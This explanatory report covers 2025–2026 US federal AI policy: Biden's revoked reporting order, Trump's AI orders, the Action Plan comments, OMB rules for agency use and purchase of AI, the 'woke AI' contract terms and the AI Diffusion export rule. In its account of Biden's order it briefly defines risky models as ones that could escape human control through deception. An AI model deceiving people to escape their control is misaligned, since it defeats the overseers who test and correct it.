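# US federal AI rules and notices in the Federal Register, 2025

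## How the January 2025 orders replaced the previous AI policy

President Donald Trump replaced federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) over four days in January 2025. On 20 January, his first day back in office, he revoked Executive Order 14110, in which President Joe Biden had called for safety reports from the developers of the largest AI models. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new goal and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for reaching it. Congress had no part in either step. Both orders appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, as did many of the AI documents that followed in 2025. The legal effect of each document depended on its type.

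### What the Federal Register prints

The Federal Register publishes presidential documents, rules, proposed rules and notices. Lawyers cite it by volume and page, so 90 FR 8741 means page 8741 of volume 90, the volume for 2025. Under 44 U.S.C. 1503 and 1507, the official edition gives the public legal notice of a document and gives the courts judicial notice of it. The web copies do not have this legal standing (Federal Register, 2025).

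An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. By itself it cannot create duties for private companies or override state law. To impose such duties, a president has to use a power that Congress has granted by statute.

Most duties on companies come from rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) defines a rule as a binding requirement from a federal agency that carries out a law of Congress, and describes the usual process for making one under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments, which it must consider before it issues the final rule. The final rule sets out its exact changes to the text of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the collection of federal rules in force. To remove a rule, the agency must publish another rule in the Federal Register that deletes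 the text. An interim final rule binds companies before the agency collects comments. The Commerce Department used this form in January 2025 for the AI Diffusion Rule, its worldwide licensing scheme for advanced AI chips.

Notices carry less weight than rules. In a request for information (RFI), for example, an agency asks the public for views. An RFI binds nobody, and the agency does not have to follow it with a rule.

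Some of the most important documents of 2025 were issued outside the rulemaking process. Agencies must follow memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in their own operations, but OMB can issue them without public comment, and they do not change the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Press releases have no legal force. If an agency announces in a press release that it will drop a rule, the rule stays in the CFR until another rule removes it.

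### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Much of it assigned tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems.

In Section 4.2 of his order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require continuing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term meant a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by escaping human control through deception. Developers had to describe their training activities and how they protected them from intruders. They also had to report who held the model weights, the numbers learned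 in training that determine what a model does, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Biden set provisional thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

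Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for authority to demand the reports. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to have Commerce propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. Section 4.2 did not require a licence or give any official the power to stop a model's release.

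Trump revoked the whole of Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, through Executive Order 14148, which he signed on 20 January 2025 and the Federal Register published on 28 January at 90 FR 8237. Most of Executive Order 14148 is a list of revoked Biden orders and memoranda. Trump later gave their number as 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order takes up one line, item (ggg), which gives its number, date and title. It is listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose deals with diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

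The revocation ended the president's instruction to Commerce to collect reports, but it did not cancel what agencies had already done. Published agency guidance remained available, OMB memoranda remained in force, and any finished rules remained in the CFR, until the responsible body changed them. In Section 3(b) of the same order, Trump told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". That instruction would have been unnecessary if the revocation had already cancelled those actions.

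### Executive Order 14179, step by step

The AI-specific version of that review came three days later in a two-page order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025, 90 FR 8741). Section 5 refers to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked, and the new order's operative sections revoke nothing. Some accounts still credit it with the revocation, including *AI in every home* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The mistake is easy to make because Trump wrote in the statement of purpose that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives".

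Section 2 is a single sentence of policy. The United States is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The sentence would matter less if it stood alone, but the rest of the order uses it as the test for what to keep. Section 3 takes its definition of AI from an existing statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). (Since Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 agencies write "Super Intelligence" for AI in new documents, with the same definition, while existing statutes and rules keep the old term, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).)

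In section 4, Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving the policy.

Section 5(a) required the same three advisers to review every policy, directive, regulation and order that agencies had issued under Executive Order 14110, and to identify any that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. The head of the agency concerned then had to suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Under that qualifier, an agency could withdraw its own guidance quickly, but a rule in the CFR generally needed a new round of proposal and comment. If an agency could not undo an action at once, it had to grant every exemption that the existing text allowed until it had finished.

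Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, on the government's use and purchase of AI. The order imposed no duties on companies and created no replacement for the reports under section 4.2.

### The request for information and who answered it

The planning began on 6 February 2025, when the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) at 90 FR 9088 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The notice asked the public for the "highest priority policy actions" and listed about twenty topics, from chips, energy use and open-source development to intellectual property, procurement and export controls, but posed no detailed questions. Replies were voluntary, could run to 15 pages and were due by 15 March. In the White House's *Public Comment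 Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, said the administration looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas".

The White House (2025) announced in April that it had published more than 10,000 comments in response to the request. NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that collected them, counted 10,068 after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions.

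In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted all the comments with a language model and corrected some of the results by hand. They counted 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society", and set aside 485 as off-topic or too vague. The "civil society" category includes private individuals, universities and advocacy groups, but also trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. IAPP's count is more useful for separating individuals from organisations, with some 755 submissions from organisations and academics and more than 9,000 from individuals.

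IAPP found that nearly all of those individuals raised the risk that AI training infringes copyright. Carvão and colleagues describe a group of 463 comments without detailed proposals, whose writers described the use of creative work as theft, dismissed AI as overhyped, and in some cases wanted development to stop. Technology companies mostly asked for light regulation, one national standard in place of state laws, and federal help with infrastructure. They disagreed on openness. Meta opposed export controls on openly released model weights, while Anthropic wanted controls on the weights of certain powerful models.

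### What the Action Plan took up

The 180-day deadline fell on 22 July, and the White House released the AI Action Plan the next day. The plan recommends over 90 actions in three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure and international policy. IAPP classes it as an advisory document without force of law. On the day of the release, Trump also signed three executive orders, which do bind agencies, on "woke AI" in government, data-centre permits and AI exports.

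The AI Action Plan gave Anthropic a good part of what it wanted. In its comment of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department unit that tested models under voluntary agreements with companies, and to build up federal capacity to test powerful models for national security risks. By July the unit had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan's text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gives the centre a role in evaluation guidelines for agencies, studies of Chinese models and research on how AI systems work inside. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists preparation for new AI security risks, such as sophisticated cyber threats, among the plan's aims. Anthropic had also argued that the law should require developers to test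 for critical national security risks if evidence showed such risks, but the plan contains no such requirement. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its comment, and that it still wanted strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development.

OpenAI and Google asked for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. OpenAI, as quoted by Carvão and colleagues, warned of a "patchwork of regulations that risks bogging down innovation". The plan is advisory, so it cannot displace state law. Under the AGORA text, it instead puts indirect pressure on states through federal funding. Agencies distributing AI-related funds should consider a state's regulatory climate and may limit funding where the state's rules would hinder the money's purpose. The same passage leaves room for states to pass "prudent laws"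 that do not unduly restrict innovation. IAPP's reading that the plan took preemption as far as possible without legislation seems fair.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments, but the plan includes neither. It instead recommends that NIST delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many commenters had praised. The plan also omits copyright, the subject most individuals wrote about, and a federal privacy law.

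The evidence does not support reading these results as a record of who had influence. In their review of research on public comments, Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a match between a policy and one group's wishes does not by itself show that the group captured the regulator. Computational studies of large comment sets have found weak associations at best between requests and final rules. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. These findings concern rulemaking, in which the agency must consider comments and build a record that a court can examine. An RFI produces a much less complete record. Trump had also set the direction before the first comment arrived, so a company that asked for less regulation in March was asking for something the administration already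 offered. Comments more plausibly influenced the plan's support for evaluations and for research on the inner workings of AI, which fit less obviously with the January orders. Nicholas Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called the plan a "handout" to entrenched companies in *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, but he thought that some of the experts' messages had got through on those points.

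### From required reports to voluntary access

The administration justified the revocation by arguing that Biden's order burdened developers. In the February request, the National Science Foundation wrote that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI" through burdensome requirements. The notice cites two of Trump's own orders as references and gives no example of a model that a company delayed or dropped. By July the White House had softened the charge, writing in the plan that Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint about what might have come next. New America, a think tank, disputed the premise in its comment, arguing that the Biden policies had built on foundations from Trump's first term and that people will not adopt AI they have no reason to trust.

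After the revocation of section 4.2, no federal order required developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to tell the government what they were training or what their safety tests had found. NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. Objections to the reporting duty are partly compatible with concern about its loss, since such a duty can be a nuisance to companies and still be the only way for officials to learn certain things. Section 4.2 restricted development only slightly, but nothing at the federal level replaced it as a source of information.

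On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses those tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company that joins can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before an early, limited release to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. Under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier outline had given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs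 AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), which judged the final version more favourable to industry.

The new arrangement allows closer scrutiny of models than Biden's in one respect, because officials can test a system themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. In most other respects it is narrower. Biden's thresholds were public and based on computing power, and developers' reports under his policy covered biological weapons, the security of model weights and plans for future training runs. The 2026 tests are secret and concern cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress might consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing before release. It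 also noted that the administration had not always relied on voluntary cooperation and had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

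## Rules for the government's own use and purchase of AI

OMB, the White House budget office, can tell agencies which AI to buy and how to use it, but it cannot regulate AI companies. A company that wants federal business has to accept the terms that agencies write into contracts. Those terms can also affect other customers, because a developer that changes how it trains or documents a model for the government will often sell the same model to them. The government can also stop buying from a company. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), agencies listed Anthropic's Claude 25 times in their records of AI use for 2025. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration told agencies to drop the company's software.

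OMB issued its two main AI memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Executive Order 14179. M-25-21 covers the government's use of AI, and M-25-22 covers its purchase of AI. A law-journal article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

### Officers, plans and inventories

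In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told every agency to name a chief AI officer. This officer both promotes AI within the agency and oversees its compliance with the risk rules, and also keeps its inventory of AI uses. In the largest agencies, the deputy secretary chairs a governance board that includes privacy and civil rights staff, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair.

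M-25-21 covers independent regulatory agencies as well as the main departments, but not AI that is part of a national security system. Its deadlines, counted from 3 April 2025, were as follows.

| Due | Duty | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Name a chief AI officer | Every agency |
| 2 July 2025 | Convene a governance board | About two dozen of the largest agencies |
| 30 September 2025 | Publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use | The same large agencies |
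| 30 September 2025, then every two years until 2036 | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency uses no covered AI | Every agency |
| 29 December 2025 | Update internal policies and write one on generative AI | Every agency |
| 3 April 2026 | Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI, or stop using it | Every agency outside the intelligence community |
| Every year | Publish an inventory of AI uses | Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community |

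After the September deadline for agencies' AI compliance plans and strategies, FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, could find only about 20 compliance plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The strictest duties apply only to high-impact AI, which Vought defined as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in certain areas. These include civil rights, access to housing, credit or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. (M-25-22 repeats the definition with the words "the primary basis", which would cover fewer systems, but it also says that the term has the meaning given in M-25-21.)

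The memorandum lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An official who decides a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision.

### A benefits tool from classification to appeal

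Suppose an agency wants software that reads disability claims and recommends whether to approve them. Deciding requests for benefits is on the list, so the agency starts by presuming that the tool is high-impact. It must then follow seven minimum practices.

The agency first tests the tool in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use, and plans how to reduce the risks. If the supplier keeps its code and model private, officials can send the tool sample claims and study the answers. The second practice is a written impact assessment, which compares the tool's expected benefits with the existing process and covers data quality, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

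Once the tool is in use, the agency has to monitor it for harmful effects and for changes in the conditions around it. A new claim form, for example, might make a once reliable tool misread answers. Claims staff need training to interpret the tool's recommendations, and the agency must provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. If the agency refuses a claim, the claimant should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and the agency may use its existing appeals process for this. Staff and the public also need a way to send feedback on the tool.

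If the tool does not comply with these practices, the agency must safely stop using it. Staff would then decide claims without its recommendations until the agency had fixed the problem. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so the claimant cannot use it to enforce these requirements and would have to rely on benefits law or other statutes. OMB and the agency's own officials are responsible for enforcing the memorandum.

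In two cases, an agency can use a high-impact tool without following every practice. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify the waiver each year. The agency must publish a summary.

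### The April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or returned them to development. The Labor Department reported full compliance, but it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. NASA also had one and had not completed the independent review. Two high-impact uses at the State Department had no recorded appeals process. Five large departments, including Justice, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, had posted no update. These findings come from the agencies' own entries and statements, which give little information about the quality of the tests.

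Some agencies complied by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department did so for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did so for a records system. Those decisions may well be right, since an office assistant is rarely the basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the government-wide inventory contains 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that many agencies had argued that the AI was not a "principal basis" for the decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said officials would find it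 much easier to judge whether AI was part of the decision process at all.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. OMB's list of uses presumed to belong in that category includes pre-employment screening, so the advice depends on treating the software as support for a decision that someone else makes.

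FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department reported one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department had not classified the tool as high-impact. The small number of waivers is weak evidence of good compliance, because agencies can avoid all seven practices more easily by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. That decision requires only one written explanation, while a waiver requires a risk assessment and yearly renewal.

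The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer much wider discretion. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop. He noted that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting duties should still apply when the officer waives one of the seven practices, but those duties don't protect a ban that exists only in the department's own rules.

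The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, at every stage from planning to retirement. Of these, 445 are high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% over 2024 and FedScoop one of nearly 70%, because they use different counts for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757, while ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives 2,133, which fits FedScoop's figure. Even 70% overstates the spread of AI, because some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for over a quarter of that increase. NASA told FedScoop that it had mainly begun to report research projects it had previously left out.

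### What M-25-22 requires of suppliers

The companion memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that agencies renew or extend after that date. It does not cover national security systems, most research, AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work, or common commercial products with AI inside them. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, for example, but one that people buy mainly for its AI functions probably is not.

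The contract must state what the agency and the supplier each own. The supplier may collect and keep agency data only when it reasonably needs the data to do the work. Unless the agency explicitly consents, the contract must permanently bar the supplier from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train AI that it offers to the public or sells commercially.

Vought also wanted to prevent lock-in, in which an agency stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. Contracts should let the agency move its data and models elsewhere, give it rights to code produced under the contract, and make prices clear. The agency must be able to test the system regularly on data the supplier has not seen, because the supplier could otherwise tune its product to pass the test.

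Agencies are also to "maximize the use" of AI developed and produced in the United States, as far as the law allows. Vought set no quota and did not explain how to classify a product with an American model and foreign components. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, drafted a standard AI clause. Its definition of American AI in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeated OMB's phrase.

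### Continuity with the Biden memoranda

The administration presented the two memoranda as a break with the past. In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* disputed that the memoranda were a break.

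Brookings is right about the governance requirements. OMB's Biden-era memorandum on AI use, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), already required chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments and testing. It also allowed waivers, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes, although the National Law Review lists them among the new features of 2025. The memorandum on purchasing, M-24-18, had already directed agencies to protect their data and avoid vendor lock-in. The preference for American products was a clearer change.

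The changes matter more to the people affected by agencies' use of AI. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, and Vought merged them. The Biden definition of rights-impacting AI already included the "principal basis" test, but the presumption then covered any listed use in which AI "significantly influenced" the outcome. The 2025 presumption requires the AI to be a principal basis. M-24-10 also required agencies to assess effects on equity, to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, and to offer a way to opt out where practicable. The seven practices of 2025 include none of these requirements. The disability claimant would have learned under the Biden rules that software had contributed to the refusal, but can now appeal without finding out.

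OMB memo M-25-21 lists outputs that discriminate based on a protected characteristic among the risks of AI, and impact assessments must describe any planned measures against unlawful discrimination. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* therefore goes too far in finding no emphasis on algorithmic bias.

The inventories do not settle the dispute. High-impact uses made up 12% of the total in 2025, down from roughly 16% for the two Biden categories in 2024, although the number of such uses rose by about 100. The lower share might suggest that the narrower test excluded many systems, but NASA's research projects account for around half of the drop.

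### Executive Order 14319 and political neutrality

On 23 July 2025, Trump went beyond the Biden approach by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (90 FR 35389). It tells agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

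Trump cited three unnamed AI models to justify the order. One changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, and another would not generate images celebrating the achievements of white people. The third generated text telling a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples involve images, but the order's binding terms cover only models that generate language.

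Agencies must put the principles into new LLM contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. A supplier that breaks the terms gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it doesn't and the agency ends the contract, the supplier pays the cost of removing the system. The order told OMB to make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. It also told OMB to let suppliers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgments, for instance by sharing the standing instructions they give the model.

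OMB's guidance, M-26-04, came on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI", and turned both principles mostly into requests for documents. Every supplier has to provide four things:

- its policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, of the kind that developers already publish
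- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, content filters, bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It should avoid asking for model weights. Agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment, to support termination for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems and models obtained under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check the open-source models before use. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

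### Objections to the neutrality terms

Critics call the principles vague. The order gives only one example of an "ideological dogma", DEI, and its description of DEI includes concepts that scholars study and dispute, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that summarised this research accurately could satisfy the first principle and still draw a complaint under the second. The administration's answer is that the order is flexible, because it tells OMB to avoid "over-prescription" and to allow for technical limits. This flexibility makes the terms easier to meet, but suppliers still have little way of knowing in advance which answers would breach the contract.

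There is also no agreed measure of neutrality. Vought suggested using matched pairs of political questions to test whether a model treats the two sides alike, but he set no passing score. Equal treatment can be inaccurate when the evidence favours one side. Suppliers can run these tests themselves, and Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for relying on self-evaluation and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

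The free-speech objection depends on whether the contract terms reach beyond what the government buys. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. Trump drew a similar distinction in the order, writing that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is a good defence of terms that apply only to the version an agency receives, but a weaker one where the order governs how companies develop a model they also sell to the public. Disclosure eases the problem because a company can keep its training choices if it reveals them.

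Suppliers had more success in negotiating the contract language. GSA published a revised draft of its clause for comment in the Federal Register in June 2026. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, including to the "unbiased AI principles". The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops that term, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, which keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but little of the neutrality one.

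The government can still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards. After a termination for cause, their liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause overrides a supplier's ordinary terms of service where the two conflict. The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which an LLM is a material feature.

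GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulations that takes effect without a formal rule. It plans a formal rulemaking for the clause but had set no dates for it by October 2026. AIP's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government Act of 2025* (2025) records that a bill to write Executive Order 14319 into law was introduced in the House in August 2025, and lists no later action.

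## Chip export controls, the export programme and data-centre permits

Export controls apply to anyone who sends a controlled item abroad and can also cover later resales, whereas purchasing terms affect only companies that want to sell to the government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It has required licences for sending the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it extended the requirement worldwide in the last week of Biden's term.

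The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule (90 FR 4544), took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Three groups of countries

The rule placed the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, in a favoured group. Companies based in those countries could buy chips without a licence for use within the group if they certified that they would not transfer the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. BIS kept its existing restrictions on Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country fell into a middle group with quotas.

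BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The White House estimated that 26.9 million TPP equalled about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The other limits convert at the same rate.

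| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| "National validated end user" status | 5.064 billion TPP per company in each country by 2027 | 320,000 |

If a Brazilian company had wanted 10,000 of these chips, or about 158 million TPP, the order would have been nearly six times the limit for small orders. The seller would have needed a licence and would have had to attach a purchase order to the application. The order would have used a fifth of Brazil's quota. BIS would have presumed approval if the quota had room, and refused if licences to other buyers had already filled it. Brazil's government could have raised the quota, to double at most, by giving the US government security assurances.

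The company could also have applied to become a validated end user. Its own allowance would then have started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, four times the size of the order, and would not have counted against Brazil's quota. In return, it would have had to meet security standards, disclose its dealings with Chinese government and military bodies, and pass a review by several US departments.

An American cloud company could build data centres in Brazil more easily if it had "universal" validated status, which let it do so under a single authorisation. It had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 25% in total in countries outside the favoured group and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

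### The control on model weights

BIS also required a licence, for the first time, to export the unpublished weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Biden had used the same figure for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. By default, BIS would refuse licences for destinations outside the favoured group, but companies from the group could store weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

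The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one, since a thief would have no reason to steal such a model. A developer could add at least 2 × 10^25 operations of its own training to a published model without a licence. Customers abroad could still use any model over the internet, because the rule covered only the transfer of weights.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

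BIS argued that controls on a short list of countries could be evaded. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where the exports needed no licence, and a worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where large shipments went. The argument was even stronger for model weights, which a thief can copy and send anywhere after a single breach. BIS set the validated users' allowances about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need, so that middle-group countries could build all but the most advanced models.

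Chip makers, AI companies, the European Union and then the new administration objected to the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release that ended enforcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials complained of "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and of damage to relations with dozens of countries "downgraded" to a second tier. BIS had also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, so a French company could buy chips freely while a Polish one, in the same single market, faced a quota.

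The quotas look like the weakest part of the design. The risk of diversion depends on who receives the chips and how well they guard them, and a national total is a poor measure of either. Quotas also give buyers who have used up their allowance a reason to consider Chinese chips. BIS acknowledged a different problem with the weights threshold, which used training operations as a stand-in for capability when better measures might emerge. The concern about diversion has lasted better than the quotas and threshold, and BIS returned to it in 2026.

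### Eighteen months without enforcement

On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised in its press release to formalise the rescission by regulation and to issue a replacement later. It did neither that year, so the rule stayed in the CFR, although BIS was able to publish other chip rules. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

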